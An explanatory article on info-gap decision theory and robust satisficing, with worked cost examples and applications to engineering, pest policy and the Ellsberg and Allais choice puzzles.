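# Info-gap robust satisficing under severe uncertainty

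## What problem is info-gap theory meant to solve?

Info-gap theory is a method for choosing between options when the decision maker has a model of the situation but cannot say how wrong it may be. Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Israel, developed it from the 1980s onwards, first for engineering problems and later as a general theory of decision. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Information Gap Decision Theory*, defines an info-gap as the disparity between what one knows and what one needs to know to make a well-founded decision. The missing knowledge may concern a single number, such as the size of an animal population, or a whole curve. The Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* gives the example of the tail of a probability distribution, which describes extreme events.

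The decision maker decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that would still deliver it across the widest range of error in the model. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing. Most people would more readily choose the option that looks best on current estimates, or put probabilities on the possible outcomes and choose the option with the best average. The case for info-gap theory starts from how these two methods can fail.

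### Risk, uncertainty and best guesses

Info-gap theory relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. Under risk, one knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer of ten thousand houses can't tell which of them will burn, but it can estimate fairly well how many will, so pooling them turns an unpredictable loss into a predictable cost. Under uncertainty there is no such group, because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique". A firm launching a new kind of product, for example, has no past launches of it to learn from.

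Economists call this second condition Knightian uncertainty, policy analysts call it deep uncertainty, and Ben-Haim usually calls it severe uncertainty. The decision maker has no trustworthy probabilities and cannot put a limit on the error in the model.

Knight thought the distinction made little difference to how a person acts in a single case. He observed that someone facing a one-off venture expresses an opinion as odds and then regards them like any other odds. A defender of probability can argue that, since people turn their opinions into odds anyway, they should do so carefully and then choose the option with the best expected result. Ben-Haim instead starts from the judgement that such odds are one more part of the model that may be wrong.

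The simplest way to use a model is to choose the option it predicts will turn out best. Ben-Haim's 2012 essay *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* calls this outcome optimization. Its weakness is clear in what the essay calls an innovation dilemma, a choice between an established technology and a new one that looks better but is less well understood. For example, a new immunization programme may promise greater benefits than the old one but also have side effects that no one has yet seen. Outcome optimization favours the new programme because its predicted outcome is better, but ignores the fact that this prediction is much less reliable than the one for the old programme.

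An assumed probability distribution makes room for error, but it is also a model and can be wrong. As Ben-Haim argues, optimizing a probabilistic outcome leaves someone just as exposed to mistakes in the model, and those mistakes are likeliest in the rare events that matter most. For example, under the normal distribution (the standard bell curve), the chance of a result more than four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean is about 1 in 32,000. Under a bell-shaped curve with the same mean and standard deviation but fatter tails (a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is about 1 in 320. A few dozen observations are often too few to distinguish the two curves, so an analyst who picks the normal curve out of habit may understate the chance of a disaster a hundredfold.

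More data would help in that case, but Ben-Haim holds that in other cases it would not, for two reasons. The first comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. What people do depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what someone will discover tomorrow, so part of tomorrow's behaviour is unpredictable in principle. A model fitted to past behaviour will miss the changes that come from new discoveries. The second reason is David Hume's problem of induction. No amount of past observation can prove that the future will resemble the past, since every such proof already assumes the resemblance. Nelson Goodman sharpened the point with the invented colour "grue", which means green up to some date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

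Hume's argument applies to every method that learns from experience, including info-gap analysis, so it gives no reason to prefer one method to another. The argument from Shackle and Popper is a strong objection to models in finance or regulation, where people change what they do in response to new knowledge, but hardly an objection to a model of a steel beam. The beam model is uncertain because nobody has measured the flaws in that particular piece of steel.

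### Good enough, and least bad

Info-gap theory draws on two earlier ideas about how to choose when knowledge is poor. One is satisficing, the American social scientist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a result that is good enough. A driver satisfices by taking the first parking space within five minutes' walk of the office instead of searching for the nearest one. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that he thought people behave this way because information about the alternatives is costly to get, and because the consequences of many decisions are unknowable anyway. Ben-Haim relies on the second reason, which would hold even with a faster computer.

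"Good enough" can be a demanding standard. A regulator, for example, may require that a plant's probability of failure stay below one in a million per year. People who say they are maximizing may also be satisficing. Ben-Haim gives the example of stockbrokers who advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth, then boast at the end of the year that they did better than other brokers. They needed to meet a threshold, which was to beat the competition. Ben-Haim distinguishes the two strategies by whether the agent wants the best possible outcome or an adequate one, and either agent may use the mathematics of optimization to get it. A robust satisficer maximizes the amount of error that the plan can tolerate while still producing an adequate outcome.

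The other idea is the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of guarding against the worst case. The decision maker finds each option's worst possible outcome and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A hiker follows this rule by carrying a raincoat under a clear sky, because getting soaked would be worse than carrying the extra weight. The rule is called maximin when results are gains and min-max when they are losses. Wald proposed a modern version of it in 1945, with the same difficulty about probabilities in mind. He wrote that in most applications one cannot even postulate that a prior probability distribution exists, and that where one does exist, it is usually unknown.

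Wald's min-max rule needs no probabilities, but it does need a worst case. An expert can sometimes supply one, but if the expert cautiously includes everything that the laws of science permit, the worst case becomes so extreme that the advice is useless. And where people understand a process poorly, or where it is changing, they may be unable to distinguish the extreme from the impossible. Ben-Haim mentions long-range climate models, whose errors scientists cannot confidently bound, and the release of a new species into an ecosystem. He recommends info-gap theory for such cases, although critics reply that it is Wald's rule in another form.

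### From radioactive waste to decision theory

Info-gap theory grew out of a measurement problem, not as a response to Knight, Simon or Wald. The Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* lists four stages in its development. The first, in 1985, concerned measuring small amounts of a toxic or radioactive substance dispersed through another material. A detector picks up the substance's radiation, but the surrounding material absorbs part of it. The reading therefore depends on where the substance lies as well as how much there is, and a weak signal may come from a little near the surface or a lot deep inside. An analyst could describe the unknown arrangement with a probability distribution, but the Technion's *Assay of Material* points out that choosing the right one would require either strong assumptions about how the substance came to be dispersed or extensive data. Ben-Haim looked for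 ways to place the detectors and interpret their readings that required neither.

Load-bearing structures came next. A hollow cylindrical shell can carry many times its own weight along its axis, but tiny dents can remove much of that strength, and the designer does not know where the dents will be or what shape they will have. In *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics*, Ben-Haim and Elishakoff (1990) represented unknown imperfections and loads with convex models. A convex model is a set of possible shapes or loads, such as all those that fit inside an ellipsoid, with no probabilities attached to its members. ("Convex" means that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set.) The engineer can then examine how the structure behaves over the whole set without judging which member is most likely.

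The third stage turned this description of ignorance into a way of comparing designs. Reliability engineers had traditionally asked for the probability that a system would accomplish its mission. In a 1996 book on the reliability of mechanical systems, Ben-Haim asked instead how wrong the models and data could be while the design still met its specification. The Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* explains that engineers should prefer a design that performs adequately over a large range of error to one that performs adequately only if their knowledge is nearly correct. They can make this comparison without knowing a probability distribution.

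That question applies beyond machines, and the 2001 book extended it to economics, medicine, environmental management and other fields. Ben-Haim added a companion question about good luck, called opportuneness: how wrong would the model have to be before a result much better than expected became possible? The second edition of *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2006) added examples from biological conservation, economic policy, preparedness against terrorism and medical decisions. It also made much more use of hybrid analyses, which combine info-gap models with probabilities, and included a theorem on when robust satisficing is more likely to succeed than direct optimization with an uncertain model. The theory can therefore accommodate probabilities, though Ben-Haim objects to relying on a distribution that nobody has good grounds to believe.

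Info-gap analysis reflects its engineering background. An engineer usually starts with a nominal design and a written specification that the product either meets or fails. Info-gap analysis similarly needs a best estimate and a minimum acceptable level of performance. A government deciding what to do about a new disease may have no firm version of either.

Ben-Haim has continued to work on the foundations of info-gap theory. His work listed in the Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy* includes a 2023 paper with Scott Cogan on learning and a chapter in the 2019 textbook *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, which covers info-gap theory alongside several other methods for the same kind of problem. The best known of these is Robust Decision Making. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes it as a method in which analysts look for robust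 strategies, identify where those strategies are vulnerable and weigh the trade-offs among them. Info-gap analysis differs from the other methods in that it starts from one best estimate and considers progressively larger deviations from it.

### The central question and an example

Ben-Haim compares the central question of info-gap theory with Wald's. An analyst who follows Wald's min-max rule wants to know how bad the worst case is, while one who uses info-gap theory wants to know how wrong the model can be while the result is still sure to be acceptable. The second question can be answered even when nobody can say how wrong the model actually is, much as an engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge would fail without forecasting the traffic. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether the answer is reassuring.

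A simple choice between two options, A and B, will serve to make this exact. Results count as losses, here costs in some unit of money, so lower is better and "good enough" means a ceiling that the cost must not exceed. That ceiling is the performance requirement. (Where results are gains, as with the return on an investment, the requirement is a floor and the same reasoning runs the other way up.)

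| | Estimated cost | Error scale |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 30 |
| Option B | 120 | 10 |

A could be a new building technique and B an established one. The estimated cost is the decision maker's best single guess, or nominal estimate, and the error scale is the unit for measuring errors in it. If the estimate is off by up to one unit, A costs between 70 and 130, and B between 110 and 130. With an error of up to two units, the ranges widen to 40–160 for A and 100–140 for B.

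The two error scales express only the decision maker's judgment that the estimate for A is three times as uncertain as the estimate for B. A decision maker who could not defend that comparison would have no basis for ranking the options by how much error each can tolerate. The scales do not limit the error, since the true cost may lie three or even ten units from the estimate. They are not standard deviations either, because the decision maker assigns no probability to the cost staying within any number of units.

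An outcome optimizer ignores the second column and chooses A, because 100 is less than 120. A robust satisficer cannot choose yet, because the table does not include the highest cost the decision maker could accept. Without that limit, the satisficer cannot calculate each option's robustness, which is the number of units of error the option could absorb before its cost exceeded the limit.

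## How is the robustness of a decision calculated?

Suppose the decision maker in the example can pay at most 125. Option A's estimated cost of 100 is 25 below this limit, and option B's estimated cost of 120 is 5 below it. Each unit of error can add 30 to the cost of A but only 10 to the cost of B. A therefore stays within the limit for errors of up to 25/30 ≈ 0.83 units, and B for errors of up to 5/10 = 0.5 units, so a robust satisficer with this limit chooses A.

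Most real problems are harder, because the unknown may be a curve or a long list of numbers, and the result may depend on it in a complicated way. The general method needs a model of the system, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty (Ben-Haim, 2008, *Info-Gap Economics*).

### The three ingredients

The model of the system is a performance function, G(r, q), which gives the result of decision r when the uncertain quantity is q. In the example, r is either A or B, q is the pair of true costs, and G is the cost of the chosen option. In a flood study, r might be the height of an embankment, q the rainfall over a season, and G the damage that a hydraulic simulation predicts. G can also be a probability, such as the chance that a structure fails, and q can be the probability distribution that this chance depends on.

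The performance requirement, Gc, is the largest acceptable loss, so a decision succeeds if G(r, q) ≤ Gc. It may come from a budget, a regulation or the decision maker's own judgement. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) notes that people usually don't settle on a final value of Gc before the analysis, but try several values and see how robust the decision is at each one.

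The last ingredient is an info-gap model, Q(h). For each horizon of uncertainty h, starting from zero, it gives the set of values that q might take if the error were no larger than h. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, describes two properties of these sets:

- **Nesting:** if h is smaller than h′, every value in Q(h) is also in Q(h′).
- **Contraction:** Q(0) contains only the nominal estimate q̃.

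Nesting makes h a measure of uncertainty, because the set for a larger h includes everything in the set for a smaller one. Contraction means that the set at h = 0 contains only the estimate, which corresponds to no error.

The sets normally grow without limit as h increases, unless the quantity is bounded by definition, like a probability, which must lie between zero and one. In the example, a cost cannot fall below zero, so the range for A stops growing downwards once h passes 3.33. This does not affect robustness, which depends only on the top of the range.

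An early version of the theory, in Ben-Haim's *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty* (1999), also required that the sets keep their shape when the estimate moves and that every deviation double when h doubles. The intervals in the example satisfy both conditions (apart from the cut-off at zero), but later papers treat these conditions as common features of info-gap models rather than part of the definition.

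### Intervals, envelopes and ellipsoids

The simplest info-gap model gives each uncertain number its own interval:

|qᵢ − q̃ᵢ| ≤ h·sᵢ for every i

Here sᵢ is the error scale of the i-th number. With two numbers, the set is a rectangle that grows around the estimate, and both errors can reach their limits at once.

An envelope model does the same for a curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, uses the example of a factory that releases toxic waste into a river. Chemical reactions and other processes remove the waste at a rate that varies with place, time and temperature, and an accurate model of that rate would be very expensive. The analyst has a rough curve ũ(t) and allows the true curve u(t) to lie anywhere within a band around it:

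|u(t) − ũ(t)| ≤ h·ψ(t)

The function ψ(t) sets the shape of the band, and h sets its width. If ψ(t) equals the estimated curve, h is a fractional error, so h = 0.2 allows the true rate to differ from the estimate by up to 20% at every point.

Within its band, the curve can change arbitrarily fast. An analyst who knows that the process changes smoothly can limit the slope of the deviation instead of its size. For earthquakes, engineers may prefer an energy model, which limits the total squared deviation over time. This limit allows one brief, violent shock or a long series of small ones.

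An ellipsoid model deals with errors that are unlikely to be extreme together. For two numbers with errors e₁ and e₂, its simplest form is

(e₁/s₁)² + (e₂/s₂)² ≤ h²

Either error can reach its limit only when the other is zero. If the analyst knows that the two errors tend to rise and fall together, they can tilt the ellipse to represent this.

Ben-Haim advises choosing the strictest family of sets that is consistent with what one knows. Most of the resulting sets are convex. He suggests this is because large-scale quantities often average many small influences, which fills in the gaps between possible values. If a single influence can only be −1 or +1, the average of two can be −1, 0 or +1, and the average of a thousand can come close to any value between −1 and +1.

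None of these models assigns probabilities, and Ben-Haim proved that no universal rule can convert h into a probability. Suppose that every set of a given size had the same probability p, wherever its centre lay. Most info-gap models have room for any number of such sets that do not overlap. The probabilities of n separate sets cannot add up to more than one, so p can be at most 1/n. This holds for every n, so p must be zero. The proof does not rule out a conversion in a particular case. If someone knew that the cost of A followed a bell curve around 100, for example, each value of h would correspond to a definite probability.

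### The robustness function

The robustness of decision r under requirement Gc is

ĥ(r, Gc) = max { h : ( max of G(r, q) over all q in Q(h) ) ≤ Gc }

The robustness of a decision is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which every value of q in the set gives an acceptable loss. If the loss is unacceptable even at h = 0, the robustness is defined as zero.

To calculate it, one first finds the worst loss at each horizon. For an option with estimated cost q̃ and error scale s, the worst cost at horizon h is q̃ + h·s. The second step is to find the largest h at which this worst cost is still within the ceiling. Setting q̃ + h·s equal to Gc and solving for h gives

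ĥ = (Gc − q̃)/s, or zero if this is negative

At a ceiling of 125, this gives scores of 0.83 for A and 0.5 for B. A's score means that A is sure to cost no more than 125 if the error is at most 0.83 units, but may cost more if the error is larger. It does not mean that A has an 83% chance of success. Robustness measures how far the guarantee extends, but doesn't measure how much of the range beyond it is also acceptable. At h = 1, for example, most of the range from 70 to 130 is still acceptable.

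The shape of the info-gap model can change which decision is preferred, as well as the robustness score. For example, a buyer can split an order between a new supplier and an established one. The estimated cost of the whole order is 100 from either supplier, with an error scale of 30 for the new one and 10 for the established one. The cost ceiling is again 125. The table shows the robustness of three ways to split the order.

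| Share to new supplier | Interval model | Ellipsoid model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.08 | 2.64 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.58 |

In the interval model both suppliers can be at their worst together, so giving any of the order to the new one only adds uncertainty. The ellipsoid model rules this out, and the most robust plan gives the new supplier a tenth of the order. This follows from Ben-Haim's result for investment portfolios that, when the estimates are equal and the errors unrelated, each share should be inversely proportional to the square of its error scale. Splitting the order is therefore justified only if the buyer can defend a judgement about which errors can occur together, whereas investors usually justify spreading their money with probabilities.

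### Why a better result costs robustness

Two theorems hold for almost every robustness function. The trade-off theorem is that a stricter requirement never has more robustness than a looser one.

The proof uses nesting. Let m(h) be the worst loss over the set Q(h). As h grows, the set gains new values and loses none, so m(h) may rise or stay level but cannot fall. A decision therefore meets its requirement at every horizon from zero up to ĥ and at none beyond it. If the ceiling comes down, m(h) reaches it at the same horizon or sooner, and so ĥ stays the same or shrinks. (The inequality would hold even without nesting, because any horizon that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. But without nesting, a decision could be safe at ĥ and unsafe at some smaller horizon, which would make the number hard to interpret.)

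For option A, cost ceilings of 125, 115 and 105 give robustness of 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17. Gaining one unit of robustness requires raising the ceiling by 30 for A but only 10 for B, which is why the ranking of the two can change with the ceiling.

Equal increases in the ceiling on loss need not add equal amounts of robustness. *Paradox of Optimal Learning* (Ben-Haim and Cogan, 2023) gives an example in which the loss is the 90% quantile of an uncertain distribution, the level exceeded only 10% of the time. The estimated level is 2.30. Robustness increases as the ceiling rises above 2.30, but never exceeds about 3.3. Doubling the ceiling to 4.6 gives half of that maximum, and doubling it again adds only another quarter of the maximum. In other problems, raising the ceiling may not change robustness at all over some range. If a cost stays at 110 until an error of more than one unit triggers a penalty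 of 40, ceilings of 115 and 145 give the same robustness.

The other theorem, which Ben-Haim calls zeroing, is that a decision has zero robustness when the requirement equals the predicted result. If A must cost no more than 100, for example, its robustness is (100 − 100)/30 = 0. More generally, contraction means that Q(0) contains only the estimate, so m(0) is the predicted loss. If every larger set contains some value that gives a worse loss, then m(h) exceeds the predicted loss for every h above zero, and only h = 0 meets the requirement.

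That proof assumes that the loss can always get worse as the uncertainty increases, a property Ben-Haim calls non-satiation. This assumption fails for a fixed-price contract. If a reliable builder has agreed to do the job for 100 and to bear any overrun, the worst cost is 100 at every horizon of uncertainty, so a ceiling of 100 has unlimited robustness.

### Does zeroing count against outcome optimization?

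Ben-Haim concludes from the two theorems that satisficing is more robust than optimizing, and that minimizing the loss has zero robustness. The zero applies to the requirement that A cost no more than 100, its predicted cost, and not to option A itself. B likewise has zero robustness if the ceiling is 120, its own predicted cost. Because every option has zero robustness when required to match its predicted result, this is no reason to prefer one option over another.

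The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, the most persistent critic of info-gap theory, makes this objection in *A Short Second Opinion on Info-Gap Decision Theory*. He points out that the option with the best predicted result usually has some robustness, and may even have the most. In the running example, for instance, outcome optimization and robust satisficing both choose A at a ceiling of 125.

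Ben-Haim and Cogan argue that since each prediction has zero robustness, it would be "fatuous or irresponsible" to prefer one option to another because its prediction is better. That does not follow, because two predictions can both be somewhat wrong and still be in the right order. We can test the ranking directly with info-gap theory by treating the cost of A minus the cost of B as the loss and requiring it to be no more than zero. At horizon h, the worst case is that A costs 100 + 30h and B costs 120 − 10h. A costs no more than B as long as 40h ≤ 20, so the ranking has a robustness of 0.5 rather than zero. Whether that is enough is a matter of judgement.

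Zeroing is a good reason not to rely on a prediction. A manager who sets the budget for A at exactly 100 leaves no margin for unfavourable error. Zero robustness does not mean that an overrun is likely, however, because the theorem also holds when the estimate is too pessimistic.

A separate argument, which does use probability, suggests that we should expect overruns. In the lecture slides *The Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2024) explains that the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate was too favourable. Suppose that two jobs would each really cost 100, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 90 or 110. The lower estimate will be 90 in three cases out of four and 110 otherwise, so it averages 95. Someone who always picks the job with the lower estimate will therefore pay an average of 5 more than estimated, although neither estimate is biased by itself.

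James Smith and Robert Winkler proposed one remedy, which is to adjust the estimates with Bayes' rule (the standard formula for combining prior probabilities with new evidence) before choosing. They showed that this removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that this adjustment requires probability distributions the decision maker may not have, and recommends robust satisficing instead.

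But robust satisficing is still partly subject to the curse. If the two jobs have the same error scale, the more robust one is the one with the lower estimate. With a ceiling of 110 and an error scale of 10, the chosen job's calculated robustness would average 1.5, whereas correct estimates would give 1. The robust satisficer has the advantage of not relying on the estimate, but still overestimates the margin for error.

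### When the best plan depends on the answer

Ben-Haim and Cogan apply the theory to problems in which optimizing the outcome seems especially hopeless. They call a learning procedure reflexive if it depends on the thing to be learned. For example, explorers who want to measure a new cave must decide how much food to carry. Too little will force them to turn back, and too much will slow them down. The ideal amount depends on the cave's depth, which they don't yet know. Ben-Haim and Cogan conclude that such a procedure usually cannot be optimized in advance. The exceptions are cases in which the same plan is best whatever the answer is.

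Ben-Haim and Cogan propose that the explorers decide how much effort they can accept, then choose the plan that stays within that limit over the widest range of depths. The explorers can make this choice beforehand because it requires only an estimate of the depth and an info-gap model around that estimate. Ben-Haim and Cogan also prove that a plan requiring less effort than another at every depth is at least as robust.

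The "paradox" arises in almost every decision under uncertainty, because the best action depends on unknown facts. The usual response is to minimize the average effort instead of the actual effort. Anyone willing to put probabilities on the depth of the cave can also do this in advance. The case for the info-gap plan therefore still depends on having no probabilities worth trusting.

The most detailed example concerns an engineer who uses a few slow simulations to fit a fast approximate model of a design. The robustness of the design rises substantially when the number of simulations goes from 4 to 8, less from 8 to 12, and hardly at all from 12 to 20. An engineer could use such figures to decide when to stop running simulations. However, each figure depends on the results of the simulations already run, so the engineer could not have calculated them all at the outset.

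### Opportuneness

One calculates opportuneness, the companion measure for good luck, in much the same way. If Gw is the loss that would count as a windfall, the opportuneness of decision r is the smallest horizon at which that loss becomes possible:

β̂(r, Gw) = min { h : ( min of G(r, q) over all q in Q(h) ) ≤ Gw }

The opportuneness function replaces each maximum in the robustness function with a minimum. Robustness requires an acceptable outcome at every value in the set, while opportuneness requires an excellent outcome at only one. A small β̂ is better because it means a small error is enough to make the windfall possible.

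For a single cost with an interval model, opportuneness is (q̃ − Gw)/s. If a cost of 90 would be a windfall, A scores (100 − 90)/30 = 0.33 and B scores (120 − 90)/10 = 3. A's lower score makes it more opportune, and A is also more robust at a ceiling of 125, so the two measures rank the options the same way here.

Robustness and opportuneness rank the two suppliers differently. Both suppliers have an estimated cost of 100 and differ only in how uncertain that estimate is. At a ceiling of 125, the established supplier has a robustness of 2.5 and the new one 0.83. But the new supplier is more opportune, because an error of 0.33 units is enough to bring its cost down to 90, while the established supplier needs an error of a full unit. A lower estimate improves both measures, whereas a larger error scale improves opportuneness but reduces robustness. The two measures therefore tend to conflict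 when the options look about equally good but one is much less certain.

Ben-Haim says that when robustness and opportuneness conflict, most decision makers put robustness first and use opportuneness to choose between options that are otherwise close. That seems wise, because opportuneness shows only that a windfall is possible at some horizon of uncertainty, even if just one value in the set would produce it.

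In some decisions the same action improves both robustness and opportuneness. Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, studied a case based on a contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The decision was how much of a spill to dig out of the soil above a drinking-water aquifer, when nobody knew how quickly the rest would seep down. They used an energy model for the unknown flow, with the legal concentration limit as the requirement and a stricter health standard as the windfall. If the flow falls in proportion to the amount left in the ground, removing more of the contaminant lowers both the estimated concentration and the possible error in it. In their formulas, every extra tonne removed then increases robustness and reduces β̂. Neither measure includes the expense of digging or the danger to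 the workers, which are the reasons to stop.

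## Why can a change in the requirement reverse the choice?

At a cost ceiling of 125, option A is more robust than option B. Raising the ceiling to 150 reverses the ranking, even though neither option has changed. A's robustness is then 1.67 and B's is 3.

| Cost ceiling (Gc) | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.33 | 0 | A |
| 120 | 0.67 | 0 | A |
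| 125 | 0.83 | 0.50 | A |
| 130 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 140 | 1.33 | 2 | B |
| 150 | 1.67 | 3 | B |

On a graph of robustness against the ceiling, each option appears as a straight line. A's line starts rising from zero at a ceiling of 100, while B's starts at 120 but is three times as steep, so the two cross at 130. Ben-Haim calls such lines robustness curves, and he calls the change in ranking where they cross a preference reversal.

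The curves cross because A's worst-case cost rises faster with error than B's. With an error of half a unit, A costs at most 115 and B at most 125. With an error of two units, A costs at most 160 and B at most 140. A strict cost ceiling allows only small errors, so A's better estimate matters most. A looser ceiling allows large errors, which add more to A's cost. When the option with the better estimate is also the more uncertain one, it is therefore preferred only under strict requirements.

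For two options like these, the robustness at the crossing is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the error scales, here 20/20 = 1. If an option has a small predicted advantage and much more uncertainty, the curves cross at a low robustness. The crossing also depends on the decision maker's judgment of the error scales. If A's scale were 20 instead of 30, the curves would cross at a ceiling of 140, and someone with a ceiling of 135 would choose A instead of B.

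### The innovation dilemma

Crossing curves are typical of innovation dilemmas, such as the choice between the old immunization programme and the new one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Managing innovation dilemmas*, gives other examples, including new drugs, weapons, toys and teaching methods. People have to decide about these innovations now, even though they will understand them better later.

In Ben-Haim's two easy cases, the decision maker has to change if the current method clearly cannot meet a critical need, and has no reason to risk changing if it meets the need comfortably. The right choice therefore depends on what one needs, and no general rule such as "always try to improve" works in every case. In the running example, B is expected to exceed a ceiling of 115, so only A leaves any room for error. At a ceiling of 150, B can be wrong by three units of error and still meet the requirement,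 so the decision maker does not need A's lower estimate.

*Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) compares polished and unpolished holes drilled in a loaded plate. Stress builds up at the edge of a hole, and the stress concentration factor is the ratio of that stress to the load applied far away. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a predicted factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave small blemishes that raise the stress sharply. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with a predicted factor of 2.9. The robustness curves cross at 3.3, so the unpolished hole is more robust if the highest acceptable factor is below that value, and the polished hole is more robust if it is above. The dilemma arises because the unpolished hole has the better predicted factor but is more uncertain.

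*Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) applies the same formula to a public controversy. The light brown apple moth, an Australian insect that feeds on many crops, was found in Berkeley, California, in 2007, and federal and state officials began a programme to eradicate it. Several University of California entomologists objected that the moth had been there for decades, could not be eradicated and was doing no damage to crops.

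Using figures typical of the case, Ben-Haim and colleagues put the estimated annual loss from doing nothing at $1.1 billion, with an error scale of $0.2 billion. Eradication has an estimated loss of $0.64 billion, including $0.09 billion for the programme. Its error scale is larger, at $0.55 billion, because the programme might fail or cause harm. The curves cross at a loss of about $1.4 billion, where both policies have a robustness of about 1.3.

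Eradication is more robust at any stricter ceiling, but its robustness there is always below 1.3. This advantage matters little to a policy maker who thinks the estimates could be wrong by a few units, because neither policy can then be relied on to keep losses under $1.4 billion. If the policy must withstand an error of three units, doing nothing is better, with a possible loss of $1.7 billion compared with $2.3 billion for eradication.

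The result also depends on whose estimates go into the analysis. The $1.1 billion estimate excludes the experts who expected no damage, which Ben-Haim and colleagues justify as a precaution. In a two-year version, they average the experts' estimates, weighting each group by how much the policy maker believes it. The curves still cross if the experts who expect no damage get 20% of the weight and the rest is split equally between those who think eradication would work and those who think it would be useless. At 70%, the curves no longer cross, because doing nothing has both a slightly lower estimated loss and less uncertainty, which makes it more robust at every ceiling. In this case, deciding which experts to believe may matter more than deciding on the ceiling.

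Ben-Haim and colleagues leave learning out of the example, although it is one of the main reasons to try something new. A trial in one county, for instance, might reduce the uncertainty about eradication before the state had to commit.

### The Ellsberg and Allais choices

Ben-Haim also uses crossing curves to explain two well-known puzzles about human choice. In both, people depart from expected utility theory, in which a person assigns each outcome a utility (a number for how much they value it), weights the utilities by probability and picks the option with the highest average.

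The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described one of the puzzles in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the statistician Leonard Savage's rules for rational choice in certain situations, and that their behaviour is nevertheless deliberate and orderly. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, uses a version with two urns. One contains 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and the other contains 100 white and black balls in an unknown mixture. People choose an urn to draw from and win $1,000 if the ball is black. Most choose the urn with the known mixture, and most choose it again when white becomes the winning colour.

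No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for black seems to think the other urn has fewer than 51 black balls. The other urn would then have more than 49 white balls, so the same person should prefer it for white.

Ben-Haim instead assumes that people want an acceptable chance of winning. Suppose someone will settle for a 45% chance and guesses that the unknown urn is half white and half black, without knowing how wrong this guess is. When black wins, the known urn offers a 51% chance, which is above 45% however wrong the guess about the other urn is, so its robustness is unlimited. The unknown urn offers a guessed chance of 50%, which can fall by a tenth of its value before it drops below 45%, so its robustness is 0.1.

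When white wins, the known urn offers a 49% chance. That is still above the required 45%, so its robustness is unlimited, while the unknown urn's is again 0.1. The person chooses the known urn both times, although their best guess slightly favours the unknown one for white. The curves for white cross, but the person would choose the unknown urn only if they required a chance above 49%, which the known urn cannot provide.

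In the lecture notes, Ben-Haim allows some uncertainty even about the known urn, arguing that people don't calculate precisely and may have only a vague sense of what a small difference in probability means. For the unknown urn, he multiplies this uncertainty by a factor η (eta) greater than 1. If η is 2 and the guess is still 50%, the curves for white cross at a required chance of 48%. Anyone who requires less than 48% chooses the known urn.

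This explanation holds only if people have a fairly modest requirement. Participants usually stake no money, so Ben-Haim suggests that the requirement may come from a hope of reward or a wish not to look foolish. He acknowledges that many other explanations fit the same choices. Ellsberg's own rule, for example, gives some weight to the best guess and the rest to the worst plausible average result.

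Ellsberg also found a minority who preferred the unknown urn whichever colour won. Robust satisficing cannot explain this preference. The unknown urn can be more robust only if its guessed chance of winning is higher than the known urn's, and this cannot be true for both colours. Opportuneness might explain it, since only the unknown urn could turn out to offer, say, a 60% chance.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the other puzzle. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000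 taken away from both options.

Ben-Haim explains the combination by supposing that people are unsure what the stated probabilities mean to them, and more unsure for some options than for others. In the first choice, he assigns the extra uncertainty to the gamble, which is reasonable because a certain sum is easier to grasp. In the second, he assigns it to the 11% chance of $500,000, which he describes as more intricate and confusing than the alternative. This second assumption is hard to accept, since both options offer a single prize at a stated chance. The explanation fails without it, because if the two options were equally uncertain, a robust satisficer who preferred the certain money would also prefer the 11% chance.

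Ben-Haim shows that if people are unsure only about how much they would value the prizes, robust satisficing agrees with expected utility theory in both choices. He considers it a strength of robust satisficing that it can accommodate people who choose either way. But this flexibility also makes the choices weak evidence for the theory, unless someone separately measures what people were unsure about.

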